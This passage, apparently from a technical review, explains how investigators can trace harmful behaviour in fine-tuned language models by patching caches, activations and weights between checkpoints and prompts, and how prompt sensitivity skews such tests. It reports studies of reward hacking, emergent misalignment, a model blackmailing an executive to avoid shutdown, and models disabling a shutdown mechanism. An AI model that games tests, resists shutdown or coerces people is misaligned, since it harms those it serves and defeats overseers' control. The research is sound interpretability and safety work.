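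The fine-tuned models relied less on their caches when training had changed them more. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and also tried full fine-tuning, which updates every weight directly instead of adding a small correction. They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5 models that had learned to answer in German, replacing the cache for every prompt token except the last. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model still answered in German when it used the original model's cache.

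| Training method | Learning rate | German replies with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | about 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |

In the opposite direction, the LoRA models' caches made the original Qwen answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every learning rate in this range. A strongly trained model can therefore pass the sufficiency test and fail the reliance test, because its cache can make the original model answer in German, but its own altered weights would produce German without that cache. At the highest learning rate for full fine-tuning, the model failed the sufficiency test too. Its cache produced German in only 21% of the original model's replies, although the fine-tuned model itself answered in German almost every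 time.

The results for misalignment were different. Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. Giving the original models the fine-tuned models' prompt caches caused misalignment in at most 1% of replies, and giving the fine-tuned models the original models' caches cut their rate to at most 2%. This pattern would be expected if the harm needs both the altered cache and the altered weights.

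Loos and Eberle tested neither large models nor reinforcement learning, while developers of large chatbots may well use full fine-tuning with several stages of reinforcement learning. Their four-way table is a good guide to which tests to run, but not to where a particular incident will fall.

### Which prompt tokens carry the change

Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache one token at a time, from the start of the prompt onwards. After the first $k$ positions, they measured how closely the target's predictions resembled each of the two unpatched models:

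$$s(k) = \frac{D_0(k)}{D_1(k) + D_0(k)}$$

Here $D_0$ is the average divergence of the patched model's next-token probabilities from the original model's, and $D_1$ is their divergence from the fine-tuned model's. A score of 0 means the predictions match the original model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's.

The score rose in jumps. In Qwen2.5, for most of the conventions and for the models trained on financial and sports advice, it rose quickly within the system prompt, at some template markers and at the tokens that spell "Qwen". The user's message added very little, but the markers between it and the reply added another jump, which was large for the dispositions. In Qwen3.5, which ran without a system prompt, almost all of the shift for conventions and dispositions came from the nine template tokens just before the reply.

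These influential tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle infer that fine-tuning tends to store a behaviour in the states at positions the model sees every time. The score is limited because it compares probabilities along a fixed text and doesn't count harmful replies, but its jumps agree with the rates they measured by sampling.

Zhao and colleagues found that the important positions depend on how widely a trained behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned models under one system prompt at a time and tested each under many others. Their measure of narrowness is

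$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

where $B$ is the rate of the behaviour and $\bar{B}$ is its average. A large $\Delta$ means that the behaviour stays with the prompt the model trained on.

They then ran reliance tests on Qwen3-4B for two behaviours: mentioning goblins, modelled on OpenAI's case, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the tests shown in the request without solving the problem. As the fine-tuned model processed its training prompt, they replaced its residual stream at one layer with the original model's. They replaced it either at the system prompt and the markers that open the user's turn, or at the assistant header (the markers that open the reply).

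Narrow behaviours, which appeared mainly under the training prompt, depended more on the states at the system prompt, while broad ones, which appeared under many prompts, depended more on those at the assistant header. In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their own training prompt, patching the system-prompt positions cut the mentions substantially, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under many prompts and showed the reverse. The same relationship between breadth and position held across the reward-hacking models, though for most of them the assistant header mattered more overall.

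Only the middle layers mattered, roughly 11 to 19 of 36. In the reward-hacking model trained as a helpful assistant, patching the header at layer 16 cut the rate from 72% to 46%. The remaining 46% doesn't show that most of the harm comes from somewhere else, because a patch at one layer leaves the fine-tuned keys and values from all earlier layers in place, and the fine-tuned weights process everything after it. Zhao and colleagues didn't copy states into the original model, so they showed that the harmful behavior relies on the header states but not that those states are enough to produce it. The link with narrowness is also a correlation across models, not the result of an intervention.

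They interpret the results to mean that the assistant header carries a default character that influences replies under every prompt, while the system-prompt positions carry characters specific to one context. The patching results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which training attaches a behaviour to whatever tokens best predict it, and a behaviour attached to the assistant header spreads because every conversation contains that header.

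### A harm at prompt tokens can come from training

In a comparison between checkpoints, both runs use the same prompt and only the weights differ. Any effect of a patch at the system prompt therefore comes from how training changed the model's processing of those words. Investigators could easily misread these results as showing that the system prompt caused the harm, because patching there removes it.

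Qwen2.5's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The prompt doesn't encourage reckless financial advice, yet its tokens carried part of the change in the model trained on such advice. Someone who saw the effect concentrated there might rewrite the prompt even though it is harmless. In Qwen3.5, the shift appeared at the template markers with no system prompt present, so deleting Qwen2.5's prompt might only have moved the effect elsewhere.

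The same site can therefore give the same result in two experiments that answer different questions:

| Swap | What differs between the runs | What a large effect at the system prompt means |
|---|---|---|
| Incident prompt and benign prompt, on the incident checkpoint | The words | The harm depends on the suspect words in this checkpoint |
| Incident checkpoint and earlier checkpoint, on the incident prompt | The weights | The harm depends on how training changed the processing of these words |

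Narrow behaviours make it easier to blame the prompt alone, because tests that reword the prompt also implicate it. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under three different system prompts, none of which mentions goblins. On average, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of replies under their training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. An investigator would find that changing the prompt nearly eliminates the goblins and that the important activations are at the system prompt. They could discover that the training was needed too only by running the same prompt on the earlier checkpoint. If the rate of the behaviour there is near zero, the prompt and the training jointly caused the harm.

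Cross-checkpoint patching also can't rule out the prompt as a cause of the harmful output, because it holds the prompt fixed and doesn't show what would have happened with a different one. Even if patching locates all of a checkpoint's effect in later layers at the reply's tokens, a benign prompt might still have prevented the harm.

The incident itself may have been a hybrid run if one version of the model used states cached by another. Companies reuse the cached states of a common prompt across many requests to save computing time, and some research systems also share them between versions of a model. Loos and Eberle cite a study that reused a pretrained model's cache in its instruction-tuned version and found that most of the models tested became more harmful. An investigator should check which weights filled the cache during the incident. If an older version did, running the prompt through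 the newer model alone may not reproduce the harm, and the fault may lie in the mismatch rather than in either checkpoint.

### Choosing the earlier checkpoint

The choice of earlier checkpoint determines which training the comparison covers. A developer deciding whether to roll back needs the previous release, which differs from the later checkpoint only by the latest update. Finding out whether the harm came from post-training at all requires the pretrained model. The difference then includes everything post-training changed, such as the chat format, refusals and tone, along with whatever went wrong.

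A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how far the answers can diverge. They trained models in two stages, first with no added system prompt and then under a specific one, with the same behaviour as the target in both stages. These are the average rates under system prompts other than the one used in the second stage:

| Training | Goblin mentions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 46.4% | 64.5% |
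| Second stage only | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Both stages | 68.0% | 71.0% |

Suppose the incident checkpoint is the model trained with both stages. The second stage added 21.6 points of goblin mentions and 6.5 points of reward hacking. Rolling back to the first-stage checkpoint would leave most of the harm. Patching between the two checkpoints would explain only those additions, and it could easily miss the states that cause the rest of the harm, because both checkpoints share them.

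The table also shows that the effect of an update depends on the training before it. The second stage alone produced almost no goblins outside its own prompt, but after the first stage it added more than 20 points. Someone comparing the model with the previous release would attribute all of those points to the latest update, even though almost none would have appeared without the earlier one.

A distant checkpoint also makes patching less reliable. Du and colleagues measured this for refusal, by steering rather than by swapping whole states. They found a direction linked to refusal in each model's residual stream, then removed each direction separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it responded to harmful requests. The unmodified model refused 98% of them. Removing its own direction cut refusals to 1%, but removing the pretrained model's direction left them at 95%. Removing the direction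 from Tulu's first post-training stage, supervised fine-tuning, cut them to 36%.

Tulu is a relative of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not an ancestor. Its direction probably worked better because Tulu, like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had learned to refuse, which the pretrained model rarely did. When a model fails to refuse, a previous release with safety training is therefore likely to be a better source of activations than the pretrained model, even if both are ancestors of the model being investigated.

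If the developer has kept a series of checkpoints, the approach that takes the least work is to run the incident prompt on each one and sample replies. The harm rate may climb gradually or jump at one step. If it jumps, the investigator can patch between the checkpoints just before and after the jump, which differ by the least training and are the most likely to have interchangeable states.

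## Combining the prompt and checkpoint comparisons inside the model

If a harm needs both the incident prompt and the incident checkpoint, neither kind of swap can explain it alone, because neither measures the interaction between prompt and checkpoint. Zhou's experiments show how to measure an interaction inside a model, although they cross early and late layers rather than prompt and checkpoint.

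### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou cuts a base model and a model fine-tuned from it at the same layer, usually about 60% of the way up. Let $U$ be the residual stream that the layers below the cut produce, at every position, and let $L$ be the layers above it. With $B$ for the base model and $D$ for its fine-tuned descendant, there are four ways to combine them. For each, $M(U, L)$ is the logit of the token the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the token the base model prefers, usually at the first point where the two disagree. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones then has two effects, depending on whose state they receive:

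$$\Delta_B = M(U_B, L_D) - M(U_B, L_B)$$

$$\Delta_D = M(U_D, L_D) - M(U_D, L_B)$$

The interaction is the difference between them:

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

If $C$ is near zero, the fine-tuned late layers work equally well on either state. If $C$ is positive, they work better on a state produced by the fine-tuned early layers. $C$ is calculated in the same way as the interaction in the table of four harm rates.

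A large effect need not involve any interaction. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's state and by 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own state. The interaction was −0.15, with an interval that included zero. The late layers could therefore apply what they had learned in fine-tuning to a state from the base model, which never had that training.

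Instruction-tuned models behaved differently. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when run on the base model's state and 2.44 when run on the instruction-tuned model's state, for an average interaction of 1.68 (95% interval 1.60 to 1.76). The interaction was positive in all five pairs and at every cut Zhou tested between 40% depth and the final layer, although it shrank from about 1.7 to 0.3 as the cut moved later. An investigator who tested the late layers only inside the instruction-tuned models might credit them with the full 2.44 logits, even though more than two thirds of that depended on earlier layers.

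Further training does not always create this dependence. When Zhou trained Llama-3.1-8B on more code or biomedical text, the interaction on a general set of prompts stayed near zero, even though each model had measurably improved in its subject.

To find out what makes the difference, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give identical answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed. In one version, the prompt asked for the format in ordinary words, and in the other it used an arbitrary code such as "::DAX::". The training was otherwise the same, and every model produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet the interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen and 4.18 higher in Llama, and it was higher with the codes in all six pairs of training runs.

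The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The rise in Qwen ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 logits across training runs. When Zhou scored only the target token, without subtracting a competitor, the rise shrank to 2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. In Llama, training on codes also raised the interaction, but it remained negative in two of the three models.

Zhou's tentative explanation is that the base model can already interpret a plain request, whereas a new code has no meaning until training changes the early layers to connect it to a format. Zhao and colleagues' goblin models resemble the second case because none of their system prompts mentions goblins. By this reasoning, harmful output that training has tied to an unrelated phrase should depend more on altered early layers than harmful output that the prompt requests outright, but nobody has tested this on harmful behaviour.

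### Where a change takes effect and where the weights store it

An attention head can look decisive under activation patching because it passes on a signal that comes from altered weights in earlier layers. Restoring the head's old weights might then do little to fix the fault.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates the two possibilities with two operations on the same prompt. The first copies a head's output from a mature checkpoint into an early one to test whether that output is enough to change the prediction. The second copies the head's weights, so the head computes a new output from the early checkpoint's own states. This tests whether what the head learned is enough. Copying the weights turned the logit difference from negative to positive in every early checkpoint.

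In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched whole models this way, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They took tasks from IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model has followed instructions. Their main example was an instruction to write the whole reply in capitals.

They first needed to measure whether a model had taken in the instruction. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one position. They did this at several layers and kept the direction that did most to make the base model follow the instruction when added to its state. The score $F$ is how closely a model's state at that layer points along this direction.

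Next, they replaced the weights of one component $c$ in the base model $B$, either an attention head or a single neuron, with the instruction-tuned model's weights. They ran the resulting model $B_c$ on the same prompts and measured the share of the gap it closed:

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(B_c, x) - F(B, x)}{F(D, x) - F(B, x)}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the instruction-tuned model, and the average is over prompts $x$. For comparison, they copied each component's activation instead of its weights and scored the result the same way.

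On the capitals task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Both effects were larger for the early neurons. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons hold much of the learned change and that the middle heads collect their signal and pass it on.

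They checked this by tracing which neurons feed the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average across six tasks, about 35% of the neurons they found for each head were also on weight patching's list. For the best-matching head, the average was about 55%. This is decent support for a link between the two sets, but other routes are possible.

When Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 5% of components into the base models, the set chosen by weight patching consistently restored more instruction-following than the set chosen by activation patching. Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because they transplanted both sets as weights, which is the operation that weight patching selects for. The six tasks were those for which they could find a reliable direction, so the pattern may not hold for instructions that a model represents less neatly.

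The method is slow when applied to individual neurons. Sun and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate, similar to attribution patching, took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method.

Learned changes in harmful behaviour may be stored mainly outside the early layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted larger blocks of weights from safety-trained models into their base models and located refusal mainly in the multilayer perceptrons and the middle of the network.

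Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped both layers and states to trace why supervised fine-tuning made one of the models, Apertus 1.5 8B, worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On summaries of textbook chapters, the model's sensitivity fell from 0.43 to −0.04, where 0 is chance and negative values mean the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Combining the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers with the base model's other 24 lowered the score to −0.50, while the opposite combination raised it to 0.59. The altered weights in the first 8 layers were therefore enough to spoil the judgment.

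But when Laubrock patched at layer 16, swapping the states at the words of the text made almost no difference, while swapping the states at the question after the text transferred the whole decline. Someone who patched only at layer 16 would locate the change at the question, even though weights in the first 8 layers could produce it. Laubrock points out that a patch shows where the difference between checkpoints sits at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. The scores of −0.50 and 0.59 lie outside the range of the two original models, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

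### Two prompts, two checkpoints and one site

An investigator can combine the prompt and checkpoint comparisons to ask whether a prompt and a training change interact through a particular internal state. This design combines published methods but is not an established protocol. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) copies states between two prompts on one checkpoint and measures how much of the prompt's effect disappears. Loos and Eberle copy states between checkpoints on one prompt. Zhou compares one effect under two conditions.

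The investigator starts with four harm margins, $M_{pc}$, where $p$ is 1 for the incident prompt and $c$ is 1 for the incident checkpoint, as in the table of harm rates. They then choose a site and save its state $s_{pc}$ in each of the four runs. Each state can be patched into each run, which gives sixteen combinations. Four of these put a state back into the run it came from, which only checks that the code works. Of the other twelve, three are enough for a first answer.

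Two of the three put the benign prompt's state into the incident prompt's run, once on each checkpoint. Writing $M_{1c}[s_{0c}]$ for the margin after this patch, the drop on checkpoint $c$ is

$$A_c = M_{1c} - M_{1c}[s_{0c}]$$

and the part of the interaction that depends on the site is $A_1 - A_0$. The third patch keeps the incident prompt and puts the earlier checkpoint's state into the incident checkpoint:

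$$K = M_{11} - M_{11}[s_{10}]$$

Suppose the chatbot with the instruction "Match the tone of the post" has become abusive after an update. The benign comparison prompt has "length" in place of "tone". The site is the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token of the instruction. The margins below are invented.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Incident checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | −4 | −3 |
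| Incident prompt | −3 | +3 |
| Incident prompt, with the benign prompt's state at the site | −3.8 | −2 |
| Incident prompt, with the earlier checkpoint's state at the site | −3 (its own state) | +2.5 |

The model favours the harmful token, by about 20 to 1, only when the incident prompt is run on the incident checkpoint. Switching to the incident prompt raises the margin by 1 on the earlier checkpoint and by 6 on the incident checkpoint, so the interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is 5.

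Putting the benign state at the site lowers the margin by 0.8 on the earlier checkpoint and by 5 on the incident checkpoint. The site therefore accounts for 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 of the interaction of 5 between the prompt and the checkpoint, leaving only 0.8 with the benign state in place. This means most of the update's change to the effect of "tone" passes through the state at this site.

That could happen because the update changed the state the model writes at the site, or because it changed how later layers use that state. The third patch helps distinguish these explanations. Replacing the incident checkpoint's state with the earlier checkpoint's lowers the margin by only 0.5, while switching entirely to the earlier checkpoint would lower it by 6. The earlier checkpoint was already writing a state that can drive the harm, but its later layers made little use of it. This points to a change in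 the layers after layer 16.

If the third patch had instead lowered the margin by 5, we would suspect the processing of the instruction in layers 1 to 16. The harm rates and the results of the two prompt patches could be the same in both cases.

To test whether only the later layers changed, the investigator can copy the earlier checkpoint's state under the incident prompt into the incident checkpoint's run on the benign prompt. If so, this fourth patch should raise the margin almost as much as the incident checkpoint's own state does. Triggering the harmful output this way would be strong evidence that the later layers changed, because the earlier checkpoint seldom produced that output itself.

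### What this reading assumes

The third patch replaces a state at one token, but later layers also use the states at other tokens, which still come from the incident checkpoint's early layers. Suppose the update had altered the state at the assistant header, and that this made the later layers respond to the tone instruction with abuse. Replacing the state at the instruction would not undo the change at the header, so the margin would barely move and the investigator would wrongly blame the later layers.

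A wider swap can rule this out. The investigator replaces the residual stream after layer 16 at every position with the earlier checkpoint's, as in Zhou's hybrid runs. If the margin stays near +2.5, the change is in the later layers. If it falls towards −3, the early layers matter through some position that the first patch missed. This swap is informative only between checkpoints, because replacing every position with the benign prompt's states would turn the run into the benign run, whatever caused the harmful output.

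The layer matters as much as the position. In another of Laubrock's experiments, fine-tuning made OLMo 2 7B much better at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Copying the fine-tuned model's states at the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onwards. Copying the states after the statement instead transferred 97% by layer 16. A signal passes through several sites in turn, so each can account for most of an interaction. In the tone example, one site accounts for 4.2, but another could still account for more than the remaining 0.8.

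The later layers must also be able to use a state from the other checkpoint. The small drop of 0.5 in the third patch suggests that they can. The benign state lowered the margin by 5, so the incident checkpoint clearly relies on this site, and a state that the later layers couldn't use would probably have lowered the margin by much more than 0.5. A large drop would be ambiguous because either a missing signal or a mismatch between the checkpoints could cause it.

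Margins on the two checkpoints also have to be comparable, so the investigator should score the same two tokens in every cell. If the checkpoints convert the final state into token scores differently, the investigator should use one checkpoint's conversion throughout. Zhou used the fine-tuned models' conversion and got an average interaction of 1.68, which was almost the same as the 1.70 from the base models' conversion.

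Training can also scale up all of a model's log-odds, which looks like an interaction between prompt and checkpoint. Laubrock varied the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. This shifted the log-odds of answering "AI" by 0.2 to 1.4 in six base models, but by 3.7 to 10.9 in five of the six post-trained versions. The post-trained models' log-odds also varied far more from text to text. Measured against that spread, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones. Much of the apparent interaction therefore came from the change of scale.

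The same could be true of the chatbot, whose response to the word "tone" grew from 1 to 6. To check, the investigator can repeat the patches with a harmless pair of instructions, such as one asking for a formal reply and one for a casual reply. If their effect also grows about sixfold, the update made the model more responsive to instructions in general, and the interaction isn't specific to the harm.

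### A close relative and its weak result

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) comes close to this crossed design. Dalton used checkpoints from two post-training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and pairs of addition problems that differed in whether a 1 is carried into a certain column. A writer checkpoint processed a problem up to a given layer. A reader checkpoint supplied the remaining layers and received the writer's states for the eight tokens before that column's calculation. Pairing each checkpoint as writer with each checkpoint as reader gave four combinations.

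Dalton also controlled for the disturbance that comes from mixing checkpoints. For each combination, the effect was

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

where $m$ is the reader's log-probability margin for the digit that the changed carry predicts. The second term uses the writer's state for the reader's own problem, so subtracting it removes most of the effect of changing checkpoints alone. An incident investigator can add the same control whenever a patch crosses both the prompt and the checkpoint, as the fourth patch in the chatbot example does.

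On 15 pairs from the models' own worked solutions, copying states at layer 27 of 32 moved the margin in the predicted direction by 0.21 to 0.38 in all four combinations. The interaction between writer and reader was −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. This looks like evidence that later training had not changed how the model represents or uses a carry.

But on 64 problem pairs built to test the method, the same patch had almost no effect, and it never produced the complete answer that the changed carry predicts. If the prompt has almost no effect through a site, that site cannot carry much of an interaction, so an interaction near zero there is little evidence about training. Dalton therefore treats the results from the 15 pairs as exploratory. In an incident, the first step is to establish that the benign state substantially lowers the harm margin on at least one checkpoint,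 before asking whether the effect differs between the two.

If those checks support a change in the later layers, the investigator can look for the weights responsible. They would copy small groups of the incident checkpoint's weights above layer 16 into the earlier checkpoint, as Sun and colleagues did with single components, and rerun both prompts each time. A group that raises the margin under the incident prompt but leaves it low under the benign one would be the most informative, because it would reproduce the interaction as well as the harm.

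## How prompt sensitivity confounds both comparisons

The chatbot example pairs one wording of the incident prompt with one benign wording. But language models often respond differently when the same request is worded or laid out differently. This prompt sensitivity can make a harm that training caused look as if the prompt caused it, or the reverse. Sampling more replies to the same prompts averages out the chance variation between replies, but not prompt sensitivity.

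### How much wording and format matter

Early studies of prompt sensitivity measured accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only their layout, such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label like "Passage" and its text. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts. Gaps that large were unusual, and with ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points.

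The effect persists in newer models and extends to harmful behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B, on insecure code or bad medical advice. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight ordinary questions, trying 200 endings and sampling 30 replies to each version. A grading model scored every reply from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). The average spread in scores between endings of the same question was 51.5 to 74.1 points, depending on the model.

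Some of that spread is probably chance. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 200 averages, and single replies have a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be about 30 points even if the endings made no difference. But chance cannot explain all of it, because Li and colleagues fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the scores of other prompts, and it predicted which endings would raise the score. In the three models they tested, the rank correlation was 0.53 to 0.75 for random endings and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases, after they grouped similar cases into bins.

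Refusals also vary with phrasing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters of paraphrases, to find cases where a model refuses one phrasing and answers another with the same intent. Overall refusal rates did not show these contradictions. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) similarly criticises safety tests of GPT-4-series models for relying on one phrasing, which assumes that a small rewording would not change the refusal.

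Some prompt details matter very little, though. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested 23 models on 11 simulated workplace tasks, each of which gave the model a chance to act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message. In more than 600,000 runs, changing the name of the tag around the model's reasoning had very small effects, while instructions about goals and independence had large ones. An investigator therefore has to measure prompt sensitivity in the case at hand.

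### Removing one instruction

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it tried to blackmail him. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues later removed one instruction from the prompt of a scenario like this, and the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

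The instruction clearly made a difference, but deleting it doesn't show why, because the deletion removed a reference to the model's goals, an order to analyse the situation, and a sentence's worth of tokens all at once. If an investigator suspects that the reference to goals caused the difference, a closer test would keep the order to analyse the situation but replace the reference to goals with a question about what the situation means for the company's customers.

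The effect may also be specific to the model. *From 8B to frontier*, which tested 22 models under five sets of instructions, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially reduced such behaviour in their latest models. If so, the same sentence might have very little effect on a newer Claude, and the blackmail required both the sentence and a susceptible model.

Edits that add text are even harder to interpret. The same Alignment Forum post describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of mathematics problems. They stopped doing this once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, which the post treats as evidence that the models had been confused. This is plausible, but the clarification also made the order firmer, which might have stopped the behaviour whatever its cause.

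### Harmless words that the harm depends on

Changing words in a prompt can remove a harmful output even when those words didn't request it. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which also made them misbehave on unrelated questions. They then replaced ten random tokens in one part of the prompt with tokens that the model represents similarly. They ran ten trials per question, and a grading model scored the replies for alignment, with higher scores for better behaviour. They also had GPT-5 rephrase the questions.

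| What changed | Qwen, average | Llama, average | Qwen, best trial per question | Llama, best trial per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7 | 40.8 | – | – |
| Text before the user's question | 73.2 | 65.5 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Tokens of the question | 36.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 74.3 |
| Template markers after the question | 44.2 | 49.5 | 69.4 | 83.8 |
| Phrasing of the question | 36.7 | 41.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 |

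The text before the question contained only the default system prompt and template markers. In one Llama example, the edits changed a date from 2023 to 2022, put "user" in capitals and added a few stray characters. The fine-tuned model had told a bored user to invest in cryptocurrency, but after the edits it suggested online games.

Patching gave a similar result without changing any words. When the original model's keys and values replaced the fine-tuned model's for the text before the question, the score rose from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama and from 39.7 to 86.5 in Qwen. Replacing the residual stream at a single layer also raised the score, most at layer 10 in Llama (to 78.7) and layer 9 in Qwen (to 65.6).

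Editing the system prompt restores good behaviour, while editing the question usually doesn't, so an investigator with access only to the fine-tuned model could easily blame the system prompt. But nothing in the prompt encourages the harm. As in Loos and Eberle's experiments, fine-tuning had apparently tied the misbehaviour to text that came before every training example, so changing that text weakened the misbehaviour.

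Swapping activations between two prompts could lead to the same mistake. If the benign prompt rewords the system prompt, its activations at the reworded positions come from text that training did not tie to the misbehaviour. Copying them into the incident run would probably remove the harm, whether or not the original instruction contributed to it.

Some of the token replacements left the template malformed, so part of the recovery may come from feeding the model unusual input. The patching result is stronger evidence because the words stayed the same. Where patching helps also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, it helped on the template markers after the question but not on the text before it.

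### Trying edits until one works

In the same table, rephrasing the question lowered Qwen's average score slightly, to 36.7, but picking the best rephrasing for each question raised it to 71.2. A developer who stopped at the first rewording that worked could therefore report a large improvement from an edit that doesn't help on average.

Sampling more replies to the winning edit would expose the part of this gain that is due to chance, but not the part that comes from real differences between wordings. Suppose half of all equivalent wordings produce a harmful reply 1% of the time and the other half 9%, and the incident prompt is one of the 9% wordings. If each meaningless edit is equally likely to produce either kind, five edits have a 97% chance of including at least one that brings the rate down to 1%. That edit will cut the rate of harmful replies by 89% every time someone repeats the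 test, but this gives no reason to blame the words it replaced.

### Checkpoints that respond differently to format

Testing only one wording can also distort the comparison between checkpoints. Sclar and colleagues found that whether LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B, two sizes of the same model, performed better could depend on the prompt's layout. If one led by at least two percentage points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two in another. Both differences were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so an experimenter who used only one of the layouts would have reported a significant lead for the model that did significantly worse in the other.

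Irrelevant content in the prompt can also change different models' behavior in opposite ways. When Järviniemi and colleagues added filler to their workplace tasks, Anthropic's models acted against people's wishes more often and Meta's less often, while Google's hardly changed. Two checkpoints from the same training line are probably more alike than models from different companies, but fine-tuning can still make them diverge.

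In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a large divergence this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on helpful conversations mixed with examples of insecure code. On standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code.

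A developer who compared checkpoints on the standard questions would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning did not cause the harm. If the developer instead started from an incident that included the Python instruction, they could wrongly blame the instruction, because deleting it would remove nearly all of the harm. The instruction asks only for a format, and it is dangerous because it resembles the insecure code in training. Running the same instruction on the model before fine-tuning would show whether the format is harmful by itself.

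Later training can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Models that then passed the standard tests could still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. If a developer chose such a model as the earlier checkpoint because it had passed those tests, the comparison would use the wrong baseline.

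### Selecting the prompt because it failed

An investigation starts with a prompt that has already produced harm, which makes its wording likely to be worse than average. Take the same wordings as before, half with a harm rate of 1% and half with 9%. A user picks one at random and gets one reply. If the reply is harmful, the probability that the wording came from the riskier half is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.09}{0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.9$$

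The expected harm rate of the incident wording is therefore 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 1% = 8.2%. A fresh rewording averages 5%, so an edit that changes nothing relevant will appear to cut the harm rate by 3.2 percentage points, or 39%.

More generally, if wordings have an average harm rate $\bar{p}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected rate of a wording selected by one harmful reply is

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{harm}] = \bar{p} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{p}}$$

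The bias is worst when harm is rare and concentrated in a few wordings. Suppose one wording in 100 causes harm half the time and the others cause it once in 10,000 replies. The incident wording then has an expected rate of 49%, while a fresh one averages 0.5%. Almost any edit will seem to remove 99% of the harm. Running the incident prompt a thousand more times won't correct this, because it really does cause harm more often than other wordings.

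Switching checkpoints can create the same illusion. Suppose the earlier checkpoint also has half its wordings at 1% and half at 9%, but whether a wording is risky there is independent of whether it is risky on the incident checkpoint. The incident wording then has an expected rate of 5% on the earlier checkpoint, the average across wordings.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Incident checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
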